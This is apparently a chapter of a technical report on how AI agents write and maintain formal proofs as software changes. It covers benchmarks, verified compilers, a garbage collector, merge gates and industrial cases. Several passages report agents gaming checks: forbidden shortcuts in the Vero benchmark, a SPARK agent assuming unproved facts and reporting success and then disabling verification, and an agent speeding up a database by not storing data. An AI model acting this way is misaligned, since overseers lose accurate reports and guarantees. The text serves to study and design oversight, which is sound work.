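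Real programs consist of many functions that share data. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tested agents on 43 Lean projects based on real repositories. Thirty were based on Python libraries and 13 on projects in verification languages. People wrote or reviewed all 2,705 specifications. For example, one requires that a new bank account have a balance of zero. In one mode, the agent received the code and had to prove that it met every specification. In the other, the agent also had to write the code. Each run had a 90-minute limit. The table shows how many of the 43 projects each agent completed.

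| Agent | Proofs only | Code and proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning effort | 25 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

These models are no longer the strongest, and the two Claude models were often still writing proofs when time ran out. The pattern of failures probably matters more than the totals. The best agent proved 87.3% of the specifications when it also wrote the code. It completed 27 of the 43 projects because its failures were concentrated in the other 16. A project has 63 specifications on average, so if the failures had been scattered at random, the agent would have completed a typical project about once in 5,000 attempts. Nine of the 16 unfinished projects had more than ten unproved specifications, and these typically all depended on the same few missing invariants.

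One missing invariant can block many proofs. Suppose the spending guard keeps a list of purchases as well as the total, `spent`, and a refund removes a purchase from the list and subtracts its amount from `spent`. One specification states that `spent` never becomes negative. An agent can't prove this from the refund code alone, because a listed purchase might be larger than `spent`. The proof needs the invariant that `spent` equals the sum of the list, and every operation has to preserve it. Proving that cancelling all purchases brings `spent` back to zero requires the same invariant. An agent that takes the specifications one at a time may fail at both proofs without noticing that both lack this invariant.

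Agents that finished a project relied on intermediate theorems, which typically made up more than 70% of the proof text in the 82 completed runs. In all but two of those runs, at least one intermediate theorem helped prove several specifications. Specifications that needed no intermediate theorems in a solution by the best agent passed 84% of the time in the other runs that included writing code, compared with 51% for those at the end of a chain of four or more. Calling functions from other files made little difference to the pass rate. The hardest specifications were about completeness, for example that an output accounts for every relevant input.

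Having agents write the code as well as the proof had mixed effects. In five runs, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one that still satisfied the specifications. It then proved all 250 of them, compared with 201 for the original algorithm. But in 17 cases, an agent completed a project when it was given the code and failed when it had to write the code itself. Some agents broke proofs or caused errors elsewhere in the project by rewriting a function. Most settled on their code early and then kept struggling with the proofs, even when changing the code might have made the proofs easier.

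Agents also tried forbidden shortcuts. Of the specifications that the best agent had not proved, 14% failed because the grading program classified the attempt as cheating. Ye, Lou and colleagues guard against this with checks much like those described earlier for optimised Lean code. They also let agents report a bad task by proving that no program could meet a specification, that several specifications contradict one another, or that the supplied code is wrong. While the team was preparing the benchmark, such proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

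### When proving from scratch could replace repair

If an agent can prove each new version from scratch with little effort, it no longer matters that proofs are brittle. After change A moved the guard's test into a helper function, an agent would write another three-line proof, and nobody would need to find out which command in the old script had failed. The question is which programs this is realistic for.

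| Program | What the proof shows | People's part | Size of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | C code follows an abstract description | Wrote the specification and proof | 200,000 lines, 23 per line of C | 20 person-years |
| OSS-Fuzz targets | No crashes or failed assertions | Had already written the fuzz tests | About 33 lines per machine instruction | A few weeks for 239 targets |
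| xv6 | Kernel invariants and correct screen output | Designed the plan and shaped intermediate specifications | 1.6 million lines, 183 per machine instruction | 102 days |
| Vero projects, best agent | All supplied specifications | Wrote or reviewed the specifications | Typically about 1,100 lines, for 65 lines of code | Up to 90 minutes each |

The ratios are only a rough guide to difficulty. The xv6 figure, for instance, divides the length of a proof that also covers several user programs by the number of instructions in the kernel alone. A high ratio is also a smaller problem than it used to be. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that the proofs for the C compiler CompCert are eight times as long as the compiler, and treats this as a limit on how much software people verify. When people wrote every line, a ratio of 33 would have made most projects unaffordable.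 Now the cost depends on the price of using agents to write the proof and how long a computer takes to check it.

The OSS-Fuzz libraries come closest to meeting the conditions for proving from scratch. Their specifications come from tests that the developers maintain anyway, the property keeps its meaning when developers add features, and different agents can work on different targets at the same time. The few weeks of work also included developing the method, so a second round should be faster. Proving every release again therefore looks plausible, but proving every edit again looks less plausible if developers make several a day.

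Repeating the whole effort after each change to a kernel like xv6 would make no sense, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich wouldn't have to, because they already have the framework, the invariants and the contracts between functions. They recently moved the entire development from Rocq to Lean, where none of the old proof scripts work. They could do this because the plan of the proof stayed the same and they only had to rewrite the details.

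This suggests dividing a proof into two parts. The *statements*, which are the invariants, contracts and intermediate theorems, took the most human thought in xv6, and the best agent in Vero got stuck when some were missing. The *scripts* that prove each statement are long, break easily and now take fairly little effort to replace. A project could keep the statements from version to version and let agents write new scripts whenever the old ones fail. For example, after an edit to one operation of the spending guard, an agent would not need to rediscover the invariant.

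Even where proving from scratch works, there is no advantage in discarding the old scripts, because they take up almost no space. An agent can try the old script first, then repair it, and start again only if both fail. The results for fixed versions therefore give a rough upper limit on the work of maintenance, since keeping a proof current should rarely take much more work than proving the new version from scratch. This limit rises if agents keep adding branches to functions that already have many, because each version is then harder to prove from scratch than the one before.

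The old proof also helps when an agent fails to prove a new version from scratch and cannot tell whether the property is false or an invariant is missing. The agent can find the first step of the old proof that no longer works and compare it with the edit. After change B, this comparison leads to the line that adds the fee.

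## What happens when agents change code and proofs together

An agent verifying a fixed program only has to find a valid proof. When the program keeps changing, the agent also has to work out whether the code, the proof or the specification is at fault, and it may be able to edit all three. Several projects in 2026 let agents work this way on successive versions of a program. These projects help test a common argument for why verified properties should last.

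### The argument that guarantees will persist

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He argued that for most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. If agents make proofs cheaper than bugs, people might stop reading AI-written code, just as they don't read the machine code that compilers produce.

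Kleppmann was mainly predicting how widely people will use verification. Applied to programs that keep changing, his reasoning becomes:

1. A proof checker rejects bad proofs, so it does no harm if a language model invents nonsense.
2. Agents can produce good proofs cheaply.
3. A harmful change has no valid proof, so the project blocks it.
4. The verified properties therefore hold in every later version.

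Kleppmann also expects the main difficulty to move from proofs to specifications, which the four steps leave out.

### Repairs to a verified compiler

The longest series of changes comes from Axon, a compiler that a coding agent wrote and verified in Lean under a developer's supervision. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) describes ACDC, which tests Axon and gives the faults it finds to repair agents.

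Axon checks each optimised program instead of proving in advance that its optimisations are correct. When an optimisation rewrites a program, it also produces a *certificate*, which states how the new program's steps and variables correspond to the old one's. A checker tests 31 conditions, and if any fails, Axon discards the new program and continues with the old one. A theorem guarantees that when the checker accepts a certificate, the new program can only do what the old one could have done. A faulty optimisation therefore cannot make Axon produce wrong code, but a checker that is too strict can reject good optimisations.

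ACDC generated random programs until the checker rejected a certificate, then prompted Claude Opus 4.8 to remove the cause. The agent could change the optimisation, the certificate or the checker, but it had to preserve Axon's main correctness theorems. If it changed the checker, it also had to update the proof that the checker is sound.

In one case, the checker was too strict about division. A division *a* / *b* can fail only if *b* is zero, but the checker also required *a* to match a variable in the original program, so it rejected a correct optimisation that moved a constant out of a loop. The agent made the checker accept any *a* with a known constant value, which added seven lines of code and 29 lines of proof.

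The agents removed the cause of every rejection that the tests found, in 14 repairs:

| Part repaired | Repairs | Code lines added / removed | Proof lines added / removed | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation or its certificate | 6 | 53 / 24 | 0 / 0 | 30 minutes | $5 |
| Checker | 8 | 113 / 49 | 551 / 257 | 51 minutes | $15 |

In the checker repairs, the agents changed five times as many lines of proof as code. The most expensive repair cost $44 and let the checker skip parts of a program that can never run. It took 31 new lines of code and 196 of proof, because the agent had to prove that the checker never skips a part that can run. The costs exclude failed attempts before a successful repair.

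The agents' task was to stop the rejections, and the proof kept them from doing this the easiest way, which would have been to make the checker accept everything. The theorem that the checker accepts only correct optimisations would then have been false, so no agent could have proved it. No proof constrained the agents' repairs to unverified code, so Rinard tested the repaired compiler on new random programs and read the repairs himself. He found no sign that the agents had tailored the repairs to the tests. The agents could begin each repair without waiting for a person to approve the previous one.

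The proofs could not protect Axon from errors in its model of the processor. In the first half hour of testing, 82% of 8,200 random assembly programs exposed a defect in the model or in the unverified code that prints assembly instructions. The model compared fractional numbers as if their binary codes were whole numbers, so it ordered negative numbers backwards, with −2 greater than −1. Axon's theorems had passed because they describe what a program does on the model. ACDC found the error by running the same instructions on a real processor. The repair replaced 24 lines of proof and reworded an axiom about comparing fractional numbers. Lean cannot check whether the new wording matches the hardware, so Axon still depends on testing for that.

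### A feature that made the old invariant false

Most of Axon's repairs left the main idea of the proof intact, but *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* describes a change that altered the main idea of a proof. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a C program that frees memory other programs no longer need. It groups objects by age and can collect a young group separately, copying the objects still in use and discarding the rest.

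CertiGC found the young objects still in use by following pointers from the running program and from objects it had already copied. It did not search the older objects. This was safe because programs could not modify an object after creating it, so an old object could never point to a younger one. The proof relied on this invariant.

The developers then wanted to let programs modify objects. Suppose a program changes an old object *x* so that it points to a young object *y*, and nothing else points to *y*. The original collector would discard *y*, although the program could still reach it through *x*. In the new version, the program records the location of each such pointer in a list called a *remembered set*, and the collector follows the pointers on that list too. The old invariant is now false, and the proof needs a new one stating that every pointer from an old object to a younger one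 is on the list.

The developers had done much of the work by hand before they began using OpenAI's Codex in April 2026. Codex proposed the new invariant and wrote its first formal version, and a person accepted it after comparing it with how the collector works. Codex could add intermediate theorems freely, but it had to discuss any new or changed definition. It also could not add an assumption to the specification without evidence that the C code needed it. The main theorem's conclusion, that garbage collection preserves all the data the running program can reach, stayed the same.

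Rocq accepted the main theorem on 29 April. Two days later, a check of its assumptions found that the specification of the C collector still contained the old invariant. The verified C code was therefore guaranteed to work only for programs that never created a pointer from an old object to a younger one, and the new feature was meant to handle such pointers. The condition was left over from the original proof and was not introduced by Codex. The project removed it and merged the new version on 3 May.

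This one feature took 415 human prompts and about 59 hours of Codex activity. Codex was most useful for the many small proofs needed after the invariant was settled, such as proofs that each step of the collector preserves it.

### Faster code and ported proofs

*Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) reports that agents repeatedly rewrote lean-zip, a compression library written by agents, to make it faster. Each new version had to satisfy the same theorem, that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. If a change broke the proof, the project could not accept it until the proof worked again. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust program. Some other libraries were faster still, and lean-zip used more memory.

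Agents can make a program faster by dropping one of its requirements. Lorica mentions an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the result passed every test. lean-zip's theorem rules out losing data, but it doesn't require the compressed file to be small, so the project also needs benchmarks for file size and speed. Lorica reports the final speed but not how often the proof broke or how much work the repairs took.

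Some projects keep the program's purpose but move its proof to a new framework. In *Proofs Promptly*, Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues (2026) used agents to port and refactor existing proofs, build verified data structures and translate unverified code into a formal language. Three experts finished the work in two weeks, and they estimate that the proofs would have taken about half a year by hand. If that means half a year of one person's time, the agents cut the work from about 26 person-weeks to six, roughly a factor of four. The estimate covers both new and existing proofs, so it does not measure maintenance alone. Ioannidis and colleagues report that the experts described the problems, reviewed agent-generated specifications and occasionally supplied a key invariant.

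An old proof can also serve as a template for a related program. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou asked Claude Code to adapt a proof about one step of a compiler to a similar step. The original proof took experts several months. The agent wrote all of the new one, about 7,800 lines, in around 96 hours. This was a more favourable case than CertiGC because the original argument still made sense for the new program, although the agent had to find some new reasoning.

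### How agents got round failing proofs

*The Prover Is the Judge* describes a collection of security software written in SPARK, with 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 proof obligations, all proved. Agents wrote almost all of it. The project mainly built new software, but the agents revised the code, contracts and proofs many times. A person set the direction and reviewed the results.

In the first version of ML-KEM, an encryption scheme, the agent could not prove some of the obligations. It added the missing facts as assumptions, which the verifier accepts without proof, and reported success. The supervisor noticed and added a rule against this to the agent's instructions. Later, the agent switched off verification for many parts of the code. An automatic ban on doing so would not have worked, because verification has to be off for some code, such as the part that handles network connections.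 The supervisor had to judge whether each case was legitimate.

Other faults passed verification even though the agent made no attempt to avoid the proof. In an implementation of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for encryption keys. Every proof obligation passed because no specification described the formula. The connection started normally, since that stage did not depend on the faulty keys. The error appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. If both ends had run the agent's code, they would have calculated the same wrong keys and the test could have passed.

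The time savings were large, but much of the software had fairly weak guarantees. The supervisor spent about six hours on FrodoKEM, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable implementation and proof. That is a factor of 40, or about 20 after counting the time spent on review and on building the agent's instructions. The paper presents this single comparison as an illustration. For FrodoKEM and all the communication protocols, the main proofs show only that the programs avoid errors such as overflow and out-of-bounds array access. The stronger proofs, which show that the code computes the right result, mostly cover simpler functions such as hashing and AES encryption.

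### Proofs about live repositories and growing models

Agents can also add proofs to software that people have already written. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated GitHub workflow in which agents study a codebase, write specifications and prove them in Lean. The agents produced more than 1,200 theorems across three real codebases with almost no human work, and found bugs in a drone autopilot.

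The number of theorems does not show how well they protect later versions. With so little human involvement, probably nobody has confirmed that most of the statements matter. Also, if the program is not written in Lean, as is likely for an autopilot, the theorems describe a Lean model of the program. If a developer changes the program but not the model, all the proofs still pass. A failed proof can therefore block a bad change only if something ensures that the model keeps matching the program.

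*Event-B Agent* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) develops formal models and proofs together in Event-B, a notation for describing a system as a set of states and events. Language models turn requirements written in ordinary language into a simple formal model, then add detail in stages. At each stage, the agent has to prove that the more detailed model preserves the properties proved earlier. If a proof fails, the agent can revise the model, the proof or both.

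In one example, the system had to find the smallest value in a list. The first model required only that the final answer be the position of the smallest value. The next added a scan through the list, and the proofs had to show that the scan still ended with a correct answer. A competing tool produced a model that passed its automatic check but worked only when the smallest value was 3, because the model never updated one of its variables.

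Event-B Agent proved 97.9% of the obligations across 27 systems, taking an average of 74 minutes per system. The average system had 182 obligations, so about four per system remained open. Even one open obligation can leave an invariant unproved. The requirements stayed the same throughout each run, so the experiment does not test how the agent would respond to a new request.

### Whether proofs lead to simpler code or fewer useful changes

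Agents sometimes rewrite code to make it easier to verify. *We have proof automation now* (ImperialViolet, 2026) describes a programmer's decompressor for the Zstandard format, written in Lean. Language models proved four important properties of one function in about 20 minutes, but first they had to change the function because it updated values step by step, a style that Lean's proof tools handle less well. In Vero, too, some agents chose simpler, slower algorithms when they could write both the code and the proof.

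*Lean for AI, AI for Lean* reports a similar preference. Claude avoided monadic code, a style programmers use for step-by-step operations, when it built a small verified programming language with about 7,400 lines of Lean. The slides attribute this to a lack of examples, so the cause may have been Claude's training more than the difficulty of the proofs.

Code that is easier to prove is not always tidier. In the SPARK project, the agent copied much of the FrodoKEM code for each version of the scheme instead of writing one general implementation. All the copies passed verification, but anyone who later changed the shared logic would have to change it in every copy.

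Proof requirements can also discourage useful features. In two of the 14 Axon repairs, the agent restricted an optimisation instead of extending the certificate to cover it. One of these optimisations moves fixed calculations out of a loop so that the program does them only once. The rewritten code was correct, but its certificate was wrong when the program could skip the loop, so the agent made Axon abandon the optimisation for such loops. Rinard regards this as reasonable engineering, since the benefit may not have justified the work of extending the certificate. The change did not slow compiled programs, because the checker had already been rejecting the optimisation in that case. The test results count the repair as a success, even though Axon still does not optimise those loops.

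lean-zip shows the opposite effect. De Moura, who created Lean, told Lorica that proofs act as guardrails, letting AI try optimisations that engineers might hesitate to make. The difference may lie in what each project asked for. lean-zip's agents needed a valid proof and a faster program, so giving up on an optimisation gained them nothing. Axon's repair agents only had to stop the rejections, and abandoning an optimisation achieved that. A project that wants ambitious changes should therefore measure the benefits it cares about as well as checking the proofs.

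### How much of the argument the evidence supports

The second premise, that agents can produce good proofs cheaply, is well supported for local repairs. The eight changes to Axon's checker cost between $7 and $44 each and took the agent less than 80 minutes. Changes that need a new central invariant are also becoming cheaper, but people still did important work on CertiGC and in *Proofs Promptly*. ImperialViolet suggests that proof effort in larger systems may grow too fast for even modern models to handle, and warns that changing a very precise type can require changes to everything that uses it.

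The size of the saving is uncertain. Estimates range from about fourfold to 40-fold, and all rest on the researchers' own comparisons with human work. Successful projects are also more likely to be published. None of the projects tracked the effort of repairing proofs over hundreds of changes, so it is unknown whether proofs become harder to maintain as agents add to them.

To support the first premise, people have to examine the checkers themselves, since Lean's checker accepted a false proof in July 2026. The third premise depends on each project's rules. In the SPARK project, the agent's first ML-KEM version passed verification because the rules let it assume whatever it could not prove.

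The conclusion also needs a fourth premise, that the statements keep describing what people want and how the real system behaves. This premise failed in several of the projects. Axon's proofs relied on a wrong model of the processor, no specification covered the SSH key formula, and CertiGC's specification excluded the programs that the new feature was for. Better proof-writing would not have exposed these problems, which people found by comparing the model with a real processor, connecting to independent software and checking a theorem's assumptions.

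### An experiment with hundreds of changes

A direct test would give an agent several hundred successive feature requests for one verified repository, with each change building on the agent's own earlier code and proofs. A long series matters because rare failures add up. If each change had a 1% chance of silently losing a property, a test with 10 changes would miss the problem about 90% of the time. Over 300 changes, the chance of at least one loss would be about 95%.

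The requests should include all the situations maintainers face. For the spending guard, some would only tidy the code, as in change A. Others would add features that the existing invariant allows, or features such as reservations that need a stronger invariant. A few would conflict with the limit, such as a request to approve every purchase from one shop. For these, the agent should ask a person before going ahead. The researchers would decide the right outcome for each request in advance.

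| What to measure | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Properties kept | Re-prove the original properties after every change and search for counterexamples when a proof fails |
| Statements altered | Compare every theorem, assumption and definition with the last approved version, and have people judge the differences |
| New behaviour left uncovered | Have reviewers check whether the specification applies to each new feature |
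| Proof size | Count lines of proof and record how long the checker takes |
| Repair cost | Record time, money and human help, including failed attempts |
| Usefulness | Test whether each requested feature works and whether the program has become slower |

The original properties should describe outward behaviour, such as the total that the guard approves, so that they still make sense if the agent reorganises the code. For the second row, *ProofPatch* is a starting point. It records which Lean statements people have reviewed and tracks whether those reviews still apply after an edit. The evaluation used 229 pairs of successive versions of Mathlib files, with 12,898 artificial review records because no real ones existed.

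A second group of agents should receive the same requests with tests but no proofs. The comparison would show which faults the proofs prevented and whether the proofs made agents slower or less likely to add features. Each group would need several runs, since the same agent can make different choices from the same starting point.

The researchers could check whether the proofs had become harder to maintain by repeating one standard change, such as moving a test into a helper function, after 1, 100, 200 and 300 requests. They would make the change on a temporary copy each time, then discard it. An increase in work per request would not be enough evidence by itself, because later requests might be more difficult. If the same standard change took ten times as much repair work at the end as at the start, the codebase itself would be the likely cause.

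No study from 2026 appears to have done all this, although several include parts of the design. Rinard reports 23 repairs to Axon, including those to its processor model and text formats, but they fixed faults rather than adding features. The CertiGC report follows a real feature through code, specification and proof, but covers only one. Mandiga and Li measured whether old proofs survive a single harmless edit, and *VerusWeave* keeps the code and specification fixed while agents repair the proof. Zhang and colleagues update a specification along with the code, but the specification is written in ordinary language.

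Studies without proofs have used more realistic series of requests. *FeatureArc* (2026) reconstructs successive stages of a feature from real project histories and makes agents extend their own code without seeing the results of hidden tests. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 61 tasks in which a simulated project keeps receiving new requirements and failure reports. The best model completed 72.1% of the tasks. Across all models, agents recovered from only 15.4% of failed stages within two correction attempts. Adding locked specifications and proofs to a benchmark like this would test whether a proof checker's more precise error messages help agents recover more often.

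## Checking proofs before every merge at the speed agents write code

When agents edit code and proofs together, the check on what enters the shared code has to be outside their control. A *merge gate* is an automatic check that a change must pass before it is merged. If the current version of a program has a valid proof, and the gate admits a change only when the resulting version has one too, then every accepted version satisfies the specification, no matter how many broken drafts the agents write.

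This works only if nobody can bypass the gate or edit its rules, and if the gate checks the version that will exist after the merge. Suppose the spending guard's helper `fits(a)` adds the fee before comparing the total with the limit. One agent moves the fee out of `fits` and into its only caller, `approve`. Meanwhile, another agent adds an operation, `subscribe(a)`, which relies on `fits` to count the fee. Each change passes when checked against the version its agent started from, and the two merge without a conflict because they edit different lines. After both merges, a subscription can exceed the limit by the fee. A project can prevent this by queuing changes and checking each one together with those ahead of it.

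### What the gate does with a change

1. It applies the change to the newest version in the queue and confirms that the locked specifications are unchanged.
2. It works out which proofs depend on the edited code, from the proof of a single function up to those of all 40 operations if the invariant has changed.
3. It reruns those proofs.
4. If any fail, an agent tries to repair them while another tool looks for a counterexample.
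5. It accepts the change if every proof passes, and rejects it if there is a run of the program that violates the property. If the change needs a different specification, or if the time runs out with neither a proof nor a counterexample, the gate sends it to a person.

Without the time limit in the last step, a search that fails to find a proof can run forever. A person who receives the change should also get the failed proof obligation and the edit that caused the failure.

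### Caching and full rechecks

Most edits don't affect most proofs, so the gate can store earlier results in a *cache*. For each result, the gate computes a hash of everything the result depends on: the code, the statement, the proof script, the contracts and definitions they use, and the versions and settings of the tools. If the hash matches a stored one, the gate reuses the stored result. Otherwise it runs the proof again.

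A cache is only as good as its list of dependencies. If the list omits a solver setting, for example, someone can change the setting and the gate will go on reusing results that no longer hold. An agent that can write to the cache could also store a pass that no checker ever produced. The project therefore needs to recheck everything at intervals, on a clean machine with an empty cache, and certainly before a release. It also has to do so when somebody finds a bug in the checker. Lean proofs are convenient for this, because people can export them as data and run them through other checkers, as de Moura explains in Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*

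If a nightly recheck fails after 200 merges and one of them is responsible, the project can find it in at most eight tests by checking the version after the 100th merge and then repeatedly halving the remaining range.

### Amazon's s2n

Amazon's s2n library implements the web-security protocol TLS. Since November 2016, its developers have run proofs about three components alongside the tests on every proposed change. One component is HMAC, a method for detecting altered messages.

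In the HMAC proof, the security argument and the official definition of HMAC almost never change, so people connected them by hand in Rocq, and the routine check skips that proof. The C code changes often. A tool named SAW translates the code and a detailed specification into formulas, and solvers check that the two agree. The specification describes what a function does to its inputs, so a programmer can usually rewrite the function's body without changing the proof.

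The team gave up some completeness for speed. SAW could not prove the result for messages of every length, so the check covered 108 combinations of six hash functions, three key sizes and six message sizes. The check took ten minutes on average. Checking every length up to TLS's limit of 16 kilobytes might have been feasible as a one-time run, but not after every edit. The team also planted realistic mistakes in the code and confirmed that the proofs failed.

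By 2018 the proofs had run 956 times, and people had updated them three times, each time before human review of the code change ended. Some of the runs followed edits to unrelated code, so three in 956 is not a failure rate.

Changes to data structures disrupt these proofs more than changes to function bodies do. Galois' *Proof Maintenance Exercises* uses a new field in HMAC's stored state as its practice example. A larger change came when the developers replaced s2n's old hashing code. According to lrstewart's issue, *EVP hashing broken the HMAC SAW proof*, the HMAC proof depended on the exact layout of the old data structures and stopped working. The developers could update the proof or abandon their own HMAC code. In April 2025 the issue was still open and unassigned.

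Amazon has extended the approach to its general cryptographic library, AWS-LC. *Formal Verification of AWS-LibCrypto* (Peng, 2024) describes how every proof must pass before a change is merged. The whole check took 30 minutes. One job took 28 of those minutes and spent most of them building an outside library, which a cache could often avoid. In 2023, about 16 of 616 pull requests (2.6%) involved proof repairs. The work now includes quantum-resistant encryption, with one tool for the C code and another for hand-written assembly. *AWS-LC Deploying Formally Verified PQ Crypto at Scale* (Kostic, 2026) explains how the tools fit together. Both Amazon libraries have proofs for selected parts only, and AISLE, a security company, reports finding logic and memory-management bugs in both.

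### Facebook's Infer

Facebook applied a weaker kind of reasoning to much more code. Its tool Infer looks for particular faults, such as memory errors, instead of proving that a program meets a full specification. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes codebases with tens of millions of lines and thousands of changes a day. Infer took 15 minutes on average to examine a change, while analysing a whole app could take more than an hour.

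Infer is fast because it is *compositional*. It computes a short summary of each function, for example that the function may return a null pointer, and uses the summary wherever other code calls that function. When one function changes, Infer doesn't have to reanalyze all the others. The summaries serve as contracts, but nobody has to write them. They also let Infer find faults that span many functions. In the encryption library OpenSSL, it traced one null pointer through five levels of calls.

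The timing of the reports mattered as much as the analysis. Infer first ran overnight, and the team assigned 20 to 30 of its findings to developers, who fixed almost none. When the same analysis ran during code review, developers fixed over 70%. They said old reports forced them to drop their current work and often concerned code they didn't know. An agent may find it easier to switch tasks, but a failed check is still most useful while the agent has the request and its own edit in context, since agents that inherited failing tests from their earlier work almost never repaired them.

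Infer reports only the faults that a change introduces, so a programmer does not have to fix everyone else's first. It can also miss faults, so a change that produces no warnings has not been verified. The team building its detector for data races (conflicting simultaneous uses of the same memory) gave up on proving programs free of them because Facebook's engineers needed a fast tool sooner.

By 2019 developers had fixed over 100,000 issues that Infer found, and Amazon, Mozilla and Spotify were using it too. In *Formal Reasoning*, O'Hearn regretted that full correctness proofs had nothing similar. He wanted "pay as you go" verification, in which each bit of extra human effort brings a measurable benefit, whereas complete proofs required a lot of work before they brought any benefit.

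### Amazon's Cedar

Cedar is a language for writing permissions, such as "interns may not create new lists". An application sends each sensitive request to Cedar's engine, which allows or denies it. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains why the team proved nothing about the engine's production Rust code. The tools for verifying Rust couldn't handle enough of the language, and the team would have had to write less natural code in every release to maintain the proofs.

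They instead wrote a simple model of the engine in Lean and proved properties of it, for example that a rule forbidding a request always overrides one permitting it. The model had 1,673 lines and the proofs 5,714. To check that the Rust code matched the model, they sent both the same random inputs and compared the answers. Each kind of test ran for six hours a day. The proofs exposed four bugs, and the random tests exposed 21. Some of the random tests covered Rust code that had no model.

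With this design, a programmer can make the Rust code faster without breaking any proofs. But only tests link the proofs to the running program, and they missed some faults. One was an error in how the Rust code checked whether a user belongs to a group or a file to a folder, which the random inputs never triggered. The team saved a small set of revealing inputs from the long runs and tested each change on them immediately, so developers didn't have to wait a day to learn about a familiar kind of mistake.

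Cedar has grown since. De Moura, in *Lean*, reports about 100 million comparisons a night and says that no version ships unless the model, proofs and tests are current. InfoQ's *Cedar Joins CNCF Sandbox* (January 2026) reported that the project was moving to vendor-neutral governance and that its users included Cloudflare and MongoDB. Amazon also runs a service that analyses Cedar policies, for instance to prove that two sets of policies allow the same requests. The service's Rust production code is likewise compared daily with a proved Lean version.

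*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports, in person-days, how much work it takes to keep the formal side up to date when the language gains a feature.

| New feature | Update to Cedar's formal model and proofs | Update to the proved analysis tool |
|---|---|---|
| Types with a fixed list of members | 3 | A few minutes |
| Dates and durations | 26 | 8 |
| Tags on users and resources | 1 | 4 |

Dates took longest partly because people had to decide what the ambiguous proposal meant. A faster prover would not have saved them that time.

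### How long the checks take and how often proofs break

| Project | What the check covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar, 2024 | All Lean proofs, and compiling the models | About 3 minutes |
| s2n, 2018 | HMAC at selected sizes | About 10 minutes |
| AWS authorization engine | All Dafny proofs, on many machines | Under 10 minutes, down from 30 |
| Infer, 2019 | One change, for selected faults | About 15 minutes |
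| AWS-LC, 2024 | All proofs | 30 minutes |

These projects are small compared with the largest recent proofs. If the 1.6 million lines of the xv6 proof took as long to check per line as Cedar's, a full check would take about 14 hours on similar hardware. This estimate is rough because checking speeds vary widely, but a proof of that size clearly needs incremental checking.

The share of changes that break a proof varies even more. It was low for AWS-LC, but most changes to the code or environment of the AWS authorization engine, which is separate from Cedar, broke at least one proof. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* that repairs delayed deployment by up to 14 days.

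The team reduced the problem by having the gate measure brittleness. The gate ran the solver on the same obligation with different random seeds and compared how much work each run took. A large variation suggests that a small edit could make the proof fail, so the gate blocked changes that made proofs much less stable. The team also rewrote the worst proofs so that the solver saw fewer definitions at once. This lengthened the proofs in the text-handling module from 300 lines to 1,100, and the number of brittle obligations in the project fell from 41 to 4.

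### A hypothetical project with 200 changes a day

Suppose agents propose 200 changes a day, 30% of them break a proof, and each repair takes an agent two hours:

- 200 × 0.30 = 60 repairs a day
- 60 × 2 = 120 hours of repair work a day
- 120 / 24 = 5 agents working without pause

Five agents are the bare minimum, because they could never make up the delay from a single slow repair. Eight agents would be busy about 63% of the time and could catch up after a bad day. At AWS-LC's rate of 2.6%, the same project would need only about ten hours of repair a day, less than half of one agent's time.

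The checks can also hold up the queue. If each check takes 10 minutes and the gate handles one change at a time, it can process 144 changes a day, fewer than the 200 that arrive. The gate could run several checks at once, treating the changes ahead of each one as if they had passed. When a change fails, the gate has to redo the checks on the changes behind it.

More machines and agents solve the problems described so far, but they don't help when the repairs all concern one shared invariant. Suppose one change adds reservations to the guard, the next adds fees charged at the end of the month, and a third adds a second currency. Each change alters the invariant, so each repair has to start from the invariant the previous repair produced. If each repair takes two hours, only 12 fit into a day. If 60 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 48 a day, however many agents the project has.

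Agents can still share the work within a repair. Suppose settling the new invariant takes 30 minutes, and re-proving the individual operations takes another 90 minutes, which nine agents can divide evenly. Each repair then takes 40 minutes, so the project can complete 36 a day. Adding more agents doesn't shorten the first 30 minutes, so the project can't complete more than 48 repairs a day. To handle more requests than that, it has to combine several into one new invariant, or divide the program so that fewer changes affect the same invariant.

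### When repairs fall behind

The strictest response is to block every change until its proof works. This keeps the guarantee intact but delays changes, including urgent security fixes, and the longer a change waits, the more likely it is to conflict with others. Developers under this pressure may start to ignore the proofs or switch them off. Galois warned that companies will quickly set proofs aside if they cannot maintain them.

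A project can instead verify a small core that rarely changes and leave the rest to ordinary tests. Amazon did this for its cloud computers with the Nitro Isolation Engine, a module that allocates resources to customers and keeps their data apart. AWS's *Isabelle/HOL* describes the proofs of the engine's correctness and security. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* recommends starting with such components, such as memory isolation and access control, but offers no measurements. This approach gives a narrower guarantee and requires redesigning the program so that nothing can bypass the core.

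For the spending guard, the core could be the `commit` function proposed earlier, the only code with the card details:

```
commit(a):
    if committed + a > limit:
        return no
    committed = committed + a
    return new_card_number(a)
```

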